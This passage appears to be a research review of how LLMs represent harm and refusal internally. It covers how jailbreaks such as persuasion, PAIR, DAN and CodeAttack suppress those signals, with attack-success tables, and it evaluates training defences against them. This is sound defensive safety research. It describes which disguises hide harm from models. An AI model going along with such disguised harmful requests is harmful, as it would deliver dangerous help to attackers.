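Checkpoints from OLMo's training also suggest that the two kinds of information arise at different stages. The moral directions had formed by the end of pretraining and changed only once afterwards, rotating by about 40 degrees. But the base model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the finished chat model's, so the chat model's refusal direction formed mostly during post-training.

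This is a small study of one model, and a less detailed comparison with three others gave mixed results. Llama 3.1's refusals seemed to draw on broad moral content, and the results for Qwen2.5 were inconclusive. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, based its refusals on harm, but its written reasoning could change whether it refused. How closely refusal depends on the harm signal probably varies with the model's training.

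### How general is the harm signal?

Even a genuine harm signal might consist of separate signals for different kinds of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each risk category in a set of harmful requests. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

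The differences between the categories' harmfulness directions affected the model's judgments. The researchers subtracted various directions from the model's representations of requests about hate, harassment or violence, then asked the model whether the requests could cause harm. It answered "No" 100% of the time when they subtracted the direction from the same category or the one for adult content. It answered "No" only 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning, and 52% with the average of all the categories' directions.

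A detector built from the harm signal showed a similar limit when the researchers tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which consists mostly of offensive or disturbing text rather than clear requests. The Qwen2 version detected only 20% to 51% of the unsafe text, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few examples from the relevant category, it detected 83% to 95%. The model evidently represented these kinds of harm too, but in a form the original examples did not cover.

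Ordinary safety-trained models therefore seem to have several related harm signals, which are partly shared across subjects and partly specific to particular ones. These signals are distinct from the decision to refuse, and at least some of the information behind them comes from pretraining. Diverse adversarial training therefore doesn't have to create a representation of harm from scratch, which counts against the strongest form of the view that it teaches models to recognize harmful intent. But most of this evidence comes from undisguised requests to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so training may still have to connect unfamiliar disguises to the signals a model already has.

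## Do different jailbreaks disturb the same internal signals?

A jailbreak can keep the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, as in mismatched generalization, or keep it from refusing even when it recognizes the harm, as in competing objectives. If all jailbreaks disturbed the same signals, one repair could cover attack styles missing from training. If they disturb different signals, a repair that works against some styles may do nothing against others, so the choice of styles to train on matters more.

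### Blocking refusal or hiding harm

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measures the harmfulness and refusal signals in three kinds of successful jailbreaks. Suffix attacks, in this case GCG, add an optimized string after the request. Template attacks insert the request into a ready-made jailbreak prompt. Persuasion attacks rewrite the request to persuade the model to answer.

Each prompt received a harm score at the last token of the request and a refusal score at the last marker before the reply, both averaged over all the model's layers. As before, a positive score means the prompt is closer to harmful or refused requests.

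Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harm score often stayed high. The models answered these requests while still representing them as harmful. With persuasion, the harm score was sometimes negative.

The researchers' harm detector, which labels a prompt harmful whenever its harm score is above zero, caught the following shares of the successful jailbreaks:

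| Model | Suffix | Template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

On the two Llama models, persuasion attacks hid harm much more often than the other attacks. On Qwen2, template attacks hid it most often, so the effect depends on the model as well as the type of attack.

Even with persuasion prompts, the attacked models' activations contained some information about harm that Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, missed. The classifier caught none of the persuasion prompts that worked on Llama 2 and only 17.8% of those that worked on Qwen2. But the test included no harmless requests in the same three disguises, so the scores could partly reflect the disguises.

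### Three attacks with three different effects

*HARC* made similar measurements for DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task. The researchers calculated harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 plain harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, then measured the strength of successful jailbreaks along each direction. They also looked for a harm signal in the model's activations while it wrote its answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27 of 32:

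| Prompt | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| DAN | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Negative | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Near zero | Suppressed | Moderate |

With DAN, the model recognized the harm, but this didn't lead it to refuse. PAIR made requests look even less harmful to the model than ordinary harmless prompts. CodeAttack prompts were hard to tell from harmless ones by either the model's harmfulness signal or its refusal signal.

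The researchers list as a main finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but PAIR left it active on Llama. Their abstract, which says attacks suppress either the harm or the refusal direction, fits the data better. In the appendix, they measured the signals at every layer and found that PAIR's harm signal was negative in nearly all of Llama's layers, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of layer 27.

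The appendix is less clear about Qwen2.5 7B. One passage places DAN and PAIR at moderate to high strength along both directions, but another reports a negative harm signal for PAIR on both models. Of the three attacks, only CodeAttack clearly had the same effect on both models, where its prompts were close to harmless ones.

It is also unclear why Llama answered PAIR prompts if its refusal signal was active. The signal may have been too weak to cause a refusal. Refusal may also depend on directions that the researchers did not measure, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several that affect it.

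### Does the signal follow harm or wording?

In both studies, the harm signal mostly survived when the jailbreak kept the words of the original request. Suffix attacks, templates and DAN add text around a plain request, while Persuasion and PAIR rewrite the request and CodeAttack turns it into part of a program. The templates that hid the harm signal on Qwen2 are an exception, because they kept the request's words.

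Ignoring text added around a request may be easier for models than working out the meaning of a rewritten one. Alternatively, the harm signal may partly track alarming words, which remain in a template but can disappear in a paraphrase. On Llama, the harm signal for PAIR prompts was most negative in the first few layers and the last few. Early layers mostly process the surface of the text, so at least some of the drop probably comes from the wording. A fair test would compare PAIR prompts with equally elaborate but harmless prompts.

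If the signal depends on wording, these attacks may have worked because the model did not identify the request in the rewritten prompt until it began to answer, rather than because it identified the request and misjudged it.

### Harm that appears during the answer

*HARC* looks for a harm signal in the model's answers to harmful requests. The model normally refuses these requests, so *HARC* removes the model's refusal direction to obtain answers. It then averages the activations over the first 32 tokens of those answers and subtracts the average for answers to harmless requests. It calculates a separate refusal direction by comparing refusals with the harmful answers.

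During successful DAN and PAIR attacks, activations were strong along both directions. The harm that PAIR had hidden in the prompt became visible once the model started to write, which fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that disguises change requests much more than answers. CodeAttack's answers had a weaker harm signal but were still distinguishable from harmless answers. *HARC* suggests that these signals come too late to stop the model because it has already started to comply.

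However, the measurements probably overstate how strongly the signals return. The researchers measured each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, so the signals would be weaker at a typical token. The harmful and harmless answers also covered different subjects, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect subject matter. On Qwen, the harmfulness and refusal directions for answers had a cosine similarity of 0.69, so the return of both signals is largely a single result. On Llama, the similarity was 0.27, so the two results are more distinct.

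### Do all successful jailbreaks have something in common?

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more uniform pattern across seven jailbreak strategies and five models. Using probes trained to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, the study found that jailbreaks made the models' internal representations of harmful prompts more like those of safe ones. It also found that jailbreaks strengthened parts of the model that favour agreement and weakened parts that favour refusal.

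As with the refusal direction, the probes may have detected the model's planned reply instead of harm. He and colleagues translated the direction their probes used into words and got words of agreement and refusal, which supports this interpretation. If it is right, the seven jailbreaks were alike in making the model comply, as every successful jailbreak does, but they could have done so in different ways.

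Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether the signs of a successful attack carry over between attack methods. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, recorded which prompts worked on five chat models, and trained probes to predict success from the activation at each prompt's last token. Half of the prompts in the data succeeded, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On new prompts that used the same methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

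The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine at a time, and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and probes often did worse than random guessing. A probe that had learned nothing relevant should do about as well as guessing, so a score well below that means some of the features it relied on predicted the wrong answer for the new attack. Probes that could combine activations in more complex ways had the same problem.

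Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts. They acknowledge that universal features could exist in a form their probes could not detect.

This result provides little evidence about whether jailbreaks hide harm, because the probes predicted whether an attack would work, not whether a request was harmful. Every prompt in the data contained a harmful request, so a perfect harm signal would have been equally high for successful and failed attacks, and useless for predicting success. All 35 methods could have left the same harm signal intact and still produced these results.

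The probes might also have learned to identify the attack method instead of the reason it worked. Suppose one method succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and another on 10 of 100. A probe that only tells the two methods apart can predict success with 90% accuracy, but it has no basis for predicting how well a third method will work. On Gemma 7B, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best one 35%, so knowing the method would have helped a good deal in predicting success. So the probes could have transferred poorly even if all the attacks worked the same way.

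Another experiment in the paper gives some evidence for shared features. While the models answered 100 plain harmful requests, the researchers shifted the models' activations towards those a probe associated with successful jailbreaks. The most effective version nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and shifting activations the opposite way reduced it. The probes were trained on jailbreaks, but the features they identified also affected responses to undisguised requests, so those features can't be entirely specific to particular disguises.

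The probes also transferred better on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning. Such a model refuses less often, so an attack's success may depend mostly on something common to all the attacks, such as whether the model can follow the prompt. If so, safety training may cause some of the differences between attacks on the other models.

### Reading harm across many disguises

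A direction calculated from plain requests can miss harm that a model represents in another form. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, trained their detector on WildGuardMix, which contains both jailbreaks and plain requests. They calculated a harmfulness direction at every layer of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method is similar to subtracting averages, but it also accounts for how much prompts of the same kind vary.

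In Llama 3.1 8B, the strength of harmful prompts along these directions stayed near zero for about the first eight layers, then rose steadily towards the last layer. The strength of harmless prompts stayed roughly flat or moved up and down. A classifier with only 288 parameters classified each prompt by seven features of its strength curve across the layers, including the curve's final height and the layer at which it crossed a threshold.

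On WildJailbreak, the detector's F1 score was between 92.1 and 98.4 out of 100, depending on the chat model. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. WildJailbreak draws on thousands of tactics, so most of these tactics seem to leave some sign of harm that the detector can read. On OLMo 2 7B, the detector scored 96.3 using only the final height, compared with 98.4 using all seven features, so most of the information was available in the last layer.

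These scores don't conflict with the near-zero harm signal that *HARC* found for CodeAttack. The detector could use features of disguised requests that are absent from plain ones. The WildJailbreak score also combines many tactics, so it could hide complete failure on a rare one.

But the detector may have relied partly on features unrelated to harm. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the harmfulness directions with random ones, the F1 score was still between 77 and 80, compared with 86 to 89 for the real directions. General differences between the prompts, such as their format, probably account for much of the score. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak also share some creators, so the training data may have included tactics like those in the test.

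The timing is also suspicious. Jailbreaks crossed the threshold at about layer 7, while prompts about social stereotypes crossed it at about layer 19. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the detector's success on jailbreaks to their harmful intent emerging gradually. But if the model needed many layers to detect the intent behind a disguise, jailbreaks should cross the threshold late. Their early crossing could mean that the detector reacts partly to the disguise itself.

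### Why the same jailbreak works on different models

If jailbreaks exploited only the gaps in one developer's safety training, they should carry over poorly to models with different training. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 prompts. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A jailbreak's strength was its average score, and it counted as successful if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or more.

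To compare two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts with the closest activations. They then divided the number of neighbours the models shared by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets. If the models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, for example, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

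The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. None of the most similar pairs had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The similarity measure used only harmless prompts, so refusals could not affect it directly. But models in the same family often have similar safety training as well as similar representations. Two small models might also resist the same encoded prompts because neither can decode them.

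Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by fine-tuning one model on another's answers to harmless prompts. They included some of the fine-tuned model's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. Jailbreaks developed on the fine-tuned model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation because the fine-tuning data contained none of the imitated model's responses to harmful requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training.

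The study suggests that these weaknesses depend partly on how a model represents ordinary text, which it learns largely in pretraining. Chang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their small models received identical safety training but failed on different jailbreaks after separate pretraining runs. The study doesn't show that different jailbreaks exploit the same flaw, because two similar models could share a separate weakness for each of the 33 strategies.

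### What a repair would have to cover

Suppose someone invents a new disguise for the stop-sign request, and the model still represents the request as harmful. This case fits the prior-recognition view well. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal could be enough, without teaching the model to see through the new disguise. The model could learn that link from plain requests or from other disguises.

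If the disguise hides the harm until the model begins its answer, strengthening that link while the model reads the prompt would do nothing, because there is no harm signal yet to trigger it. The developer could train the model on similar disguises so that it recognizes the harm earlier, or train it to stop when its answer becomes harmful. The second approach might protect against unfamiliar disguises, because the answers change less than the requests do.

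Defending against PAIR may not always require either remedy. In *AttentionSwitch*, head scaling with 15 plain requests was enough to make the models reject most PAIR attacks. That would be surprising if PAIR removed every sign of harm from the prompt. The models may have represented the harm in a form that *HARC*'s direction missed, or head scaling may have amplified the refusal signal that PAIR leaves active at least on Llama.

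Disguises like CodeAttack are harder to handle, since they leave almost no harm signal in the prompt and a weaker one in the answer. *HARC*'s training method, which ties harm and refusal together, moved DAN and PAIR prompts into the region of harmful requests but left CodeAttack prompts near the harmless ones. *HARC* suggests including such attacks when calculating the directions. For these attacks, the developer does need examples from the same family, or from one close enough to produce the same signals, as the attack-style view predicts.

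The number of attack styles in a training set is therefore a poor measure of its variety. Fifty role-play templates might all block refusal in the same way and teach a model nothing about requests hidden in code. On Llama, a training set with one template, one kind of paraphrase and one kind of programming task could cover more of the ways jailbreaks work. Developers could check a set's variety before training by measuring the harm and refusal signals for a few examples of each style and for harmless requests in the same style.

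## Does the training objective change what is learned from the same attacks?

A developer can also keep the training requests the same and change the training objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In ordinary refusal training, the target response to every harmful request is a short apology. The target could instead be reasoning that leads up to a refusal, a statement of what the user wants, or the answer the model would have given to the same request without a disguise. Developers can also train the model's activations directly. If a model trained on the same requests resists new disguises under one objective but not under another, its failures under the second can't come only from having seen too few attacks.

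### Refusals alone

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested refusal training on base models, which have had no safety training that could have included jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 refusals of plain harmful requests and 30,000 helpful answers to other requests, all generated by GPT-4o.

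They then tested the models on new plain requests and on four kinds of jailbreak that were absent from training. Jailbreak Chat uses popular human-written prompts, many of them role-play. Self Cipher tells the model that the conversation is in cipher and shows it examples of harmful answers. The other two put requests in the past tense or use persuasion, often with a fictional scenario. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each answer was unsafe. The table also includes models trained to reason before refusing, and one column in which the refusal-trained model gets 64 tries at each prompt and needs only one safe answer:

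| Test requests | 8B, refusals | 8B, refusals, best of 64 | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

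Both refusal-trained models handled plain requests almost perfectly but failed badly on all four jailbreaks. The larger model did worse on Jailbreak Chat and Self Cipher, perhaps because it was better at following elaborate instructions.

More plain data did not reliably help either. Jailbreak Chat succeeded against the 8B model 31.5% of the time after training on 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful examples, and 45.5% of the time after training on the larger set. Past-tense attacks succeeded less often with the larger set, at 50% compared with 66%. The larger set also had twice as many helpful examples for each harmful one, which may have made the model more willing to follow instructions.

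### Does one safe answer in 128 show knowledge?

A model that fails on a disguised request may be unable to recognize the harm, or it may recognize the harm but rarely act on it. To test this, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and counted the attack as a failure if the best answer was safe. This cut attack success by an average of 60%, probably in relative terms, since the four jailbreaks' success rates against the 8B model averaged only about 61% to begin with. They conclude that the model has enough latent knowledge about safety, but that refusal training fails to draw it out consistently.

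The measure strongly favors the model because even a rare safe answer is likely to appear over many attempts. A model that gave harmful answers 98% of the time would still produce a safe one within 128 tries for about 92% of prompts, so its best-of-128 attack success rate would be only about 8%. In deployment, repeated sampling helps the attacker instead, because a user gets one answer and an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again.

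A rare safe answer may also have nothing to do with whether the request is harmful. After training on thousands of apologies, a model may occasionally begin with one regardless of the prompt. It might also give a confused or irrelevant answer, which a judge would label as safe. The experiment did not test harmless requests in the same disguises, and sampling 128 answers to them would help to separate these possibilities. If the model refused those just as often, its refusals of harmful requests would be due to chance.

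On about a third of the persuasion prompts, all 64 of the 8B model's answers were harmful. If its chance of answering one of those prompts safely were as high as 5%, it would have had only a 4% chance of giving 64 harmful answers. Whatever the model had learned about harm had almost no influence on its answers to those prompts.

Best-of-many sampling shows that the model can produce a safe answer, so training might only need to make that answer more likely. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the model recognized the request.

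### Where disguised requests land inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failures in the models' activations. They relied on a result from the theory of learning across different kinds of data, which in its informal version reads

ε(test) ≤ ε(train) + d + λ.

Here ε(test) is the error on new attacks, ε(train) is the error on the kind of request used in training, d is the distance between the two kinds of prompt in the model's activations, and λ is the error that even the best possible model of that type would make. The refusal-trained model had almost no error on plain requests but a large error on jailbreaks, so either d or λ must be large.

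In two-dimensional plots of the refusal-trained model's activations, plain harmful requests formed a group well away from helpful ones, but the jailbreaks lay among the helpful requests. In the model trained to reason, almost all the jailbreaks lay apart from the helpful requests and closer to the plain harmful ones. The researchers say that training on bare refusals made the model rely on shortcuts, while training on reasoning produced a more robust representation.

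The plots fit that explanation but can't prove it. The helpful requests were ordinary ones, so a model that represented every odd-looking prompt as suspicious would separate the groups equally well. Two other defences in the comparison, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT), also separated the groups cleanly. LAT trains a model while disturbing its activations, and LLM-LAT, a model trained this way, refused nearly every harmless XSTest question in Liu and colleagues' tests. A clear gap between jailbreaks and ordinary requests therefore doesn't show that a model can tell harmful prompts from those that only sound alarming.

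### Reasoning before refusing

The alternative in Wang and colleagues' study is Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. GPT-4o receives each harmful request with guidelines for reasoning in steps, reflecting on that reasoning, scoring the safety of its current approach from 0 to 1, and taking the scores into account before answering. A filter keeps only the responses that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal. The researchers then remove the guidelines and train the model on the request followed by the reasoning and refusal, so it learns to reason this way without being told to. Users see only the final answer.

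The harmful requests were the same plain ones as in refusal training, and neither version contained a jailbreak. The average success rate of the four jailbreaks still fell from 61% to 16% for the 8B model, and from 69% to 15% for the 70B model. Scores on maths, coding and tool use did not fall on average. So 5,000 plain requests can teach a base model to resist jailbreaks it has not seen. This fits the prior-recognition view much better than the view that a model needs varied jailbreaks to learn about harm.

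A smaller experiment with 800 harmful requests shows which part of the reasoning mattered. Jailbreak Chat succeeded 31.5% of the time after training on bare refusals and 30.0% after training on step-by-step reasoning alone. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered the rate to 11.0%, and requiring the answer to take the scores into account lowered it further to 4.5%. Against Self Cipher, reasoning alone lowered the rate from 50.0% to 2.5%.

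The models' written reasoning on one role-play jailbreak helps explain this. The version that only reasoned called the request harmful but complied because the prompt had asked for two answers from two characters. The version with scores gave its own approach a safety score of 0.0 and also complied. Only the version that had to use its scores refused. The first two versions could evidently express that the request was harmful, but they lacked a link from that judgment to the answer. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a model's answer, but in this case requiring the model to use its scores changed its behaviour as expected.

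However, the comparison changes more than the objective. GPT-4o's reasoning contains far more information about why a request is harmful than an apology does, so the smaller model may have learned some of its judgment from GPT-4o rather than from its own pretraining. The smaller model also does more computation before each answer. The researchers did not measure whether the reasoning models refused harmless requests in the same disguises.

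The protection was also uneven. Persuasion still worked 44% of the time on the 8B model. PAIR, with up to 60 attempts at each request, succeeded on 68% of requests, compared with 96% after refusal training. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to watch for ethical problems even in virtual situations, lowered PAIR's success rate from 68% to 14%. The same sentence did not help the refusal-trained 8B model. But the researchers wrote it after seeing that most successful PAIR attacks used virtual roles or scenarios, so it addresses an attack style they already knew about.

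The gains were much smaller on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. Persuasion attacks succeeded 32% of the time before the reasoning training and 26% after it, and the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 21% to 6%. Circuit breakers and LAT did better than the reasoning training against both attacks.

### Grading the model on its own answers

Han and colleagues kept refusal as the desired behaviour but changed how the model learns it. Their method, On-Policy Consistency Training, uses two copies of one model. The teacher stays frozen and sees the plain request, which it normally refuses. The student sees the disguised version and writes an answer. The teacher doesn't write anything. It only supplies the probability it would have given to each token of the student's answer. For each token y, training looks at the difference

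δ = log P(student writes y, given the disguised request) − log P(teacher writes y, given the plain request),

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written.

Suppose the student sees the stop-sign request as a film scene, and only three first words are possible:

| First word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.09 |
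| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.90 | −1.50 |
| "Well" | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The average δ, weighted by how often the student would choose each word, is about 2.32. Training reduces this average by making "Sure" less likely and "Sorry" more likely. It reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and the student then responds to the film scene as it would to the plain request.

The baseline was supervised fine-tuning, in which the teacher generates its refusal once and the student learns to reproduce that text after the disguised request. The student therefore only practises continuing refusals that the teacher began. In consistency training, the student practises on its own answers, including bad ones, and those answers change as it learns.

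Both methods used the same 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with a role-play or scenario jailbreak. On 100 other requests with fixed jailbreaks of the same kind, both nearly eliminated harmful answers. The adaptive attack separated them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against each defended model separately, then let it make up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests that it had not practised on. An attack succeeded if any attempt did. The table also gives scores on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, to show what the training cost:

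| Model | Attack success: undefended | After fine-tuning | After consistency training | MATH-500: undefended | After fine-tuning | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

In the paper's detailed results, fine-tuning protected models well and consistency training protected them better. The attacker succeeded on an average of 9.6% of requests against the fine-tuned models and under 1% against the models given consistency training. The paper reports the fine-tuned average inconsistently elsewhere. The abstract gives a defence rate of 87%, the introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate, and the main text gives a success rate of 5%. The detailed results rule out the introduction's figure.

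The training objective made a difference on the two Qwen models, where the attacker succeeded on 14 and 10 of the 83 requests after fine-tuning but on none and one after consistency training. On gpt-oss-20b, the fine-tuned model was as safe as the consistency-trained one, but only because fine-tuning had ruined it. Consistency training also lowered Qwen3 8B's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points, almost as much as fine-tuning did.

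Han and colleagues attribute consistency training's advantage to practice on the model's own answers, and suggest that fine-tuned models tend to memorize the surface forms in their training data. But consistency training also gave the model more practice. On Qwen3 4B, it sampled eight answers to each request in each of 18 passes through the data, or 144 answers per request, while fine-tuning repeated one fixed answer five times. A fairer fine-tuning baseline would use as many different refusals and train for as long.

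This test doesn't show how the student would respond to an unfamiliar disguise. Every training jailbreak used role-play or a scenario, and the attacker started from examples of the same kind, so its new attacks were probably similar. All 100 pairs were harmful, and the jailbreak tests contained no harmless scenes, so the student could have learned to refuse any request for a scene. Because the teacher is the original model, the method doesn't teach the model anything new about harm, as the researchers acknowledge, and only extends an existing refusal to another form of the request.

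### Stating the intent first

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to state the real aim of a request before responding. On the harmful-intent view, adversarial training would teach models to recognize this aim internally. Their method, Intent-FT, uses 100 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. For each one, a larger model sees both the disguised request and its plain version, and explains how to get from the disguise to the real aim. The model being trained sees only the disguised request and learns to produce this explanation, followed by a safe response.

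Another 500 examples each pair an ordinary harmless instruction with a statement of intent and a helpful answer. The statements don't label requests as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead to a needless refusal. After training, a marker placed after the request makes the model begin its response with a statement of intent.

The researchers compared Intent-FT with ordinary safety fine-tuning on plain harmful requests. DeepInception hides a request in layers of fiction, the adaptive suffix attack combines a fixed template with an optimized string, and a forced opening supplies the first words of a harmful answer. Attack success rates were as follows:

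| Model and training | PAIR | DeepInception | Adaptive suffix | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 88% | 49% | 90% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary safety fine-tuning | 98% | 37% | 92% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Intent-FT | 19% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 99% | 63% | 99% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary safety fine-tuning | 100% | 5% | 94% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Intent-FT | 22% | 6% | 49% | 3% |
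| GPT-4.1 mini, original | 98% | 86% | 63% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary safety fine-tuning | 96% | 69% | 48% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Intent-FT | 40% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Intent-FT greatly reduced the success of every attack. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini also refused fewer harmless XSTest questions after this training, so general caution is unlikely to explain the result. However, XSTest measures how models respond to alarming words, not to disguised requests.

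These rates count only answers that GPT-4.1 scored 10 out of 10 for harm. Qwen's answers under the adaptive suffix attack averaged 7.5, so many of those below the cutoff were probably still harmful. The attacks may also have been less new to the models than they seem, because WildJailbreak's tactics include many kinds of role-play and fiction, and some of the 100 training examples may well have resembled PAIR or DeepInception prompts.

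The main comparison also can't isolate the effect of stating the intent, because the training data for ordinary safety fine-tuning contained no disguised requests. A fair baseline would train on the same 100 disguised requests with plain refusals. Yeo and colleagues came closer in an additional experiment, where they started from a pretrained Llama model and compared training with and without the intent statements. The version with statements again resisted PAIR much better. But they liken the version without statements to ordinary safety fine-tuning, so its training data may also have lacked disguised requests.

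Llama stayed highly vulnerable when the researchers trained it on the 500 harmless examples alone, so training it to state an intent was not enough by itself. Harmful answers declined steadily as the researchers added disguised examples, and 60 were enough to give strong protection. The model apparently had to practise finding the request behind a disguise. This is close to the rule in the four-cell example, where a model undoes disguises and judges what is left, but Llama seems to have also learned to undo disguises it had not practised on.

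The researchers also gave the original models PAIR prompts that had worked on them, adding the finished models' statements of intent as context. GPT-4.1 mini then resisted almost every attack, Llama resisted many more than before, and Qwen improved only a little. So for two of the three models, spelling out the aim often led to a refusal without any new training. Some of the attacks might have failed after any change to the prompt, since PAIR had tuned them to the original wording. Adding a statement of intent from an unrelated request would have tested this.

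### Why the refusal direction weakened

Intent-FT also changed the models' internal activations. Yeo and colleagues calculated a refusal direction as a difference between average activations, following Arditi and colleagues. This direction was shorter than in the original models, and removing it disabled refusal far less. Removing the Intent-FT direction from the original models' activations also had little effect. On their own, these measurements could suggest that the training had damaged the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

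This is mostly because the form of the answers changed. The researchers checked which words the activations just before the reply made most likely. In the original Llama, harmful requests led to "cannot" and "I", the beginnings of a refusal, while harmless ones led to "Here". After Intent-FT, both led to words such as "first", "the" and "to", because every answer now opened with a statement of intent. The first word no longer depended on whether the model would refuse or help, so the average activations for the two kinds of request were closer together, and subtracting them gave a weaker direction.

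Plots of the activations still showed a clear separation between harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the weakened refusal direction at double strength could still make the models comply, so the direction kept some connection to refusal. The decision to refuse seems to have moved to a later point in the answer. A refusal direction measured at a fixed token can therefore shrink even when the model recognizes harm as well as before, and comparisons before and after training need to allow for this.

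### Training the signals themselves

*HARC* acts directly on the harmfulness and refusal directions. For each harmful training request, it measures the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, p(harm), and does the same for the refusal direction just before the reply, p(refuse). The loss is

L(harmful) = max(0, 0.5 − p(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − p(refuse)).

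A harmful request with a similarity of 0.4 to the harm direction and −0.1 to the refusal direction has a loss of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Most of this loss comes from the missing refusal signal, so training mainly strengthens that signal. The loss reaches zero once both similarities are at least 0.5. For harmless requests, the loss is max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refuse)), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. A matching pair of losses applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. The method recalculates the directions every 200 steps because training gradually changes them.

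The paper calls this coupling, although the formula does not make either signal depend on the other. Training raises both signals on the same requests, but whether they also rise together on a new disguise has to be tested. After training, the two directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers, which suggests that some real connection formed.

The full method also trains the model on the text of refusals and adds a penalty for changing its answers to harmless requests. *HARC* tests these parts separately on the same training data, which makes it the cleanest comparison of objectives among these methods. The harmful requests came from the circuit-breaker training set and included no prompts from the test attacks. The harm scores below are average judge scores, rescaled so that 0 is a refusal and 1 is full compliance, although the paper incorrectly calls them success rates.

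| Training | Llama: PAIR | Llama: persuasion | Llama: CodeAttack | Llama: XSTest refused | Qwen: PAIR | Qwen: persuasion | Qwen: CodeAttack | Qwen: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 10.9% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 23.9% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and penalty | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 6.5% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 9.6% |
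| Full method | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 3.5% | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 2.6% |

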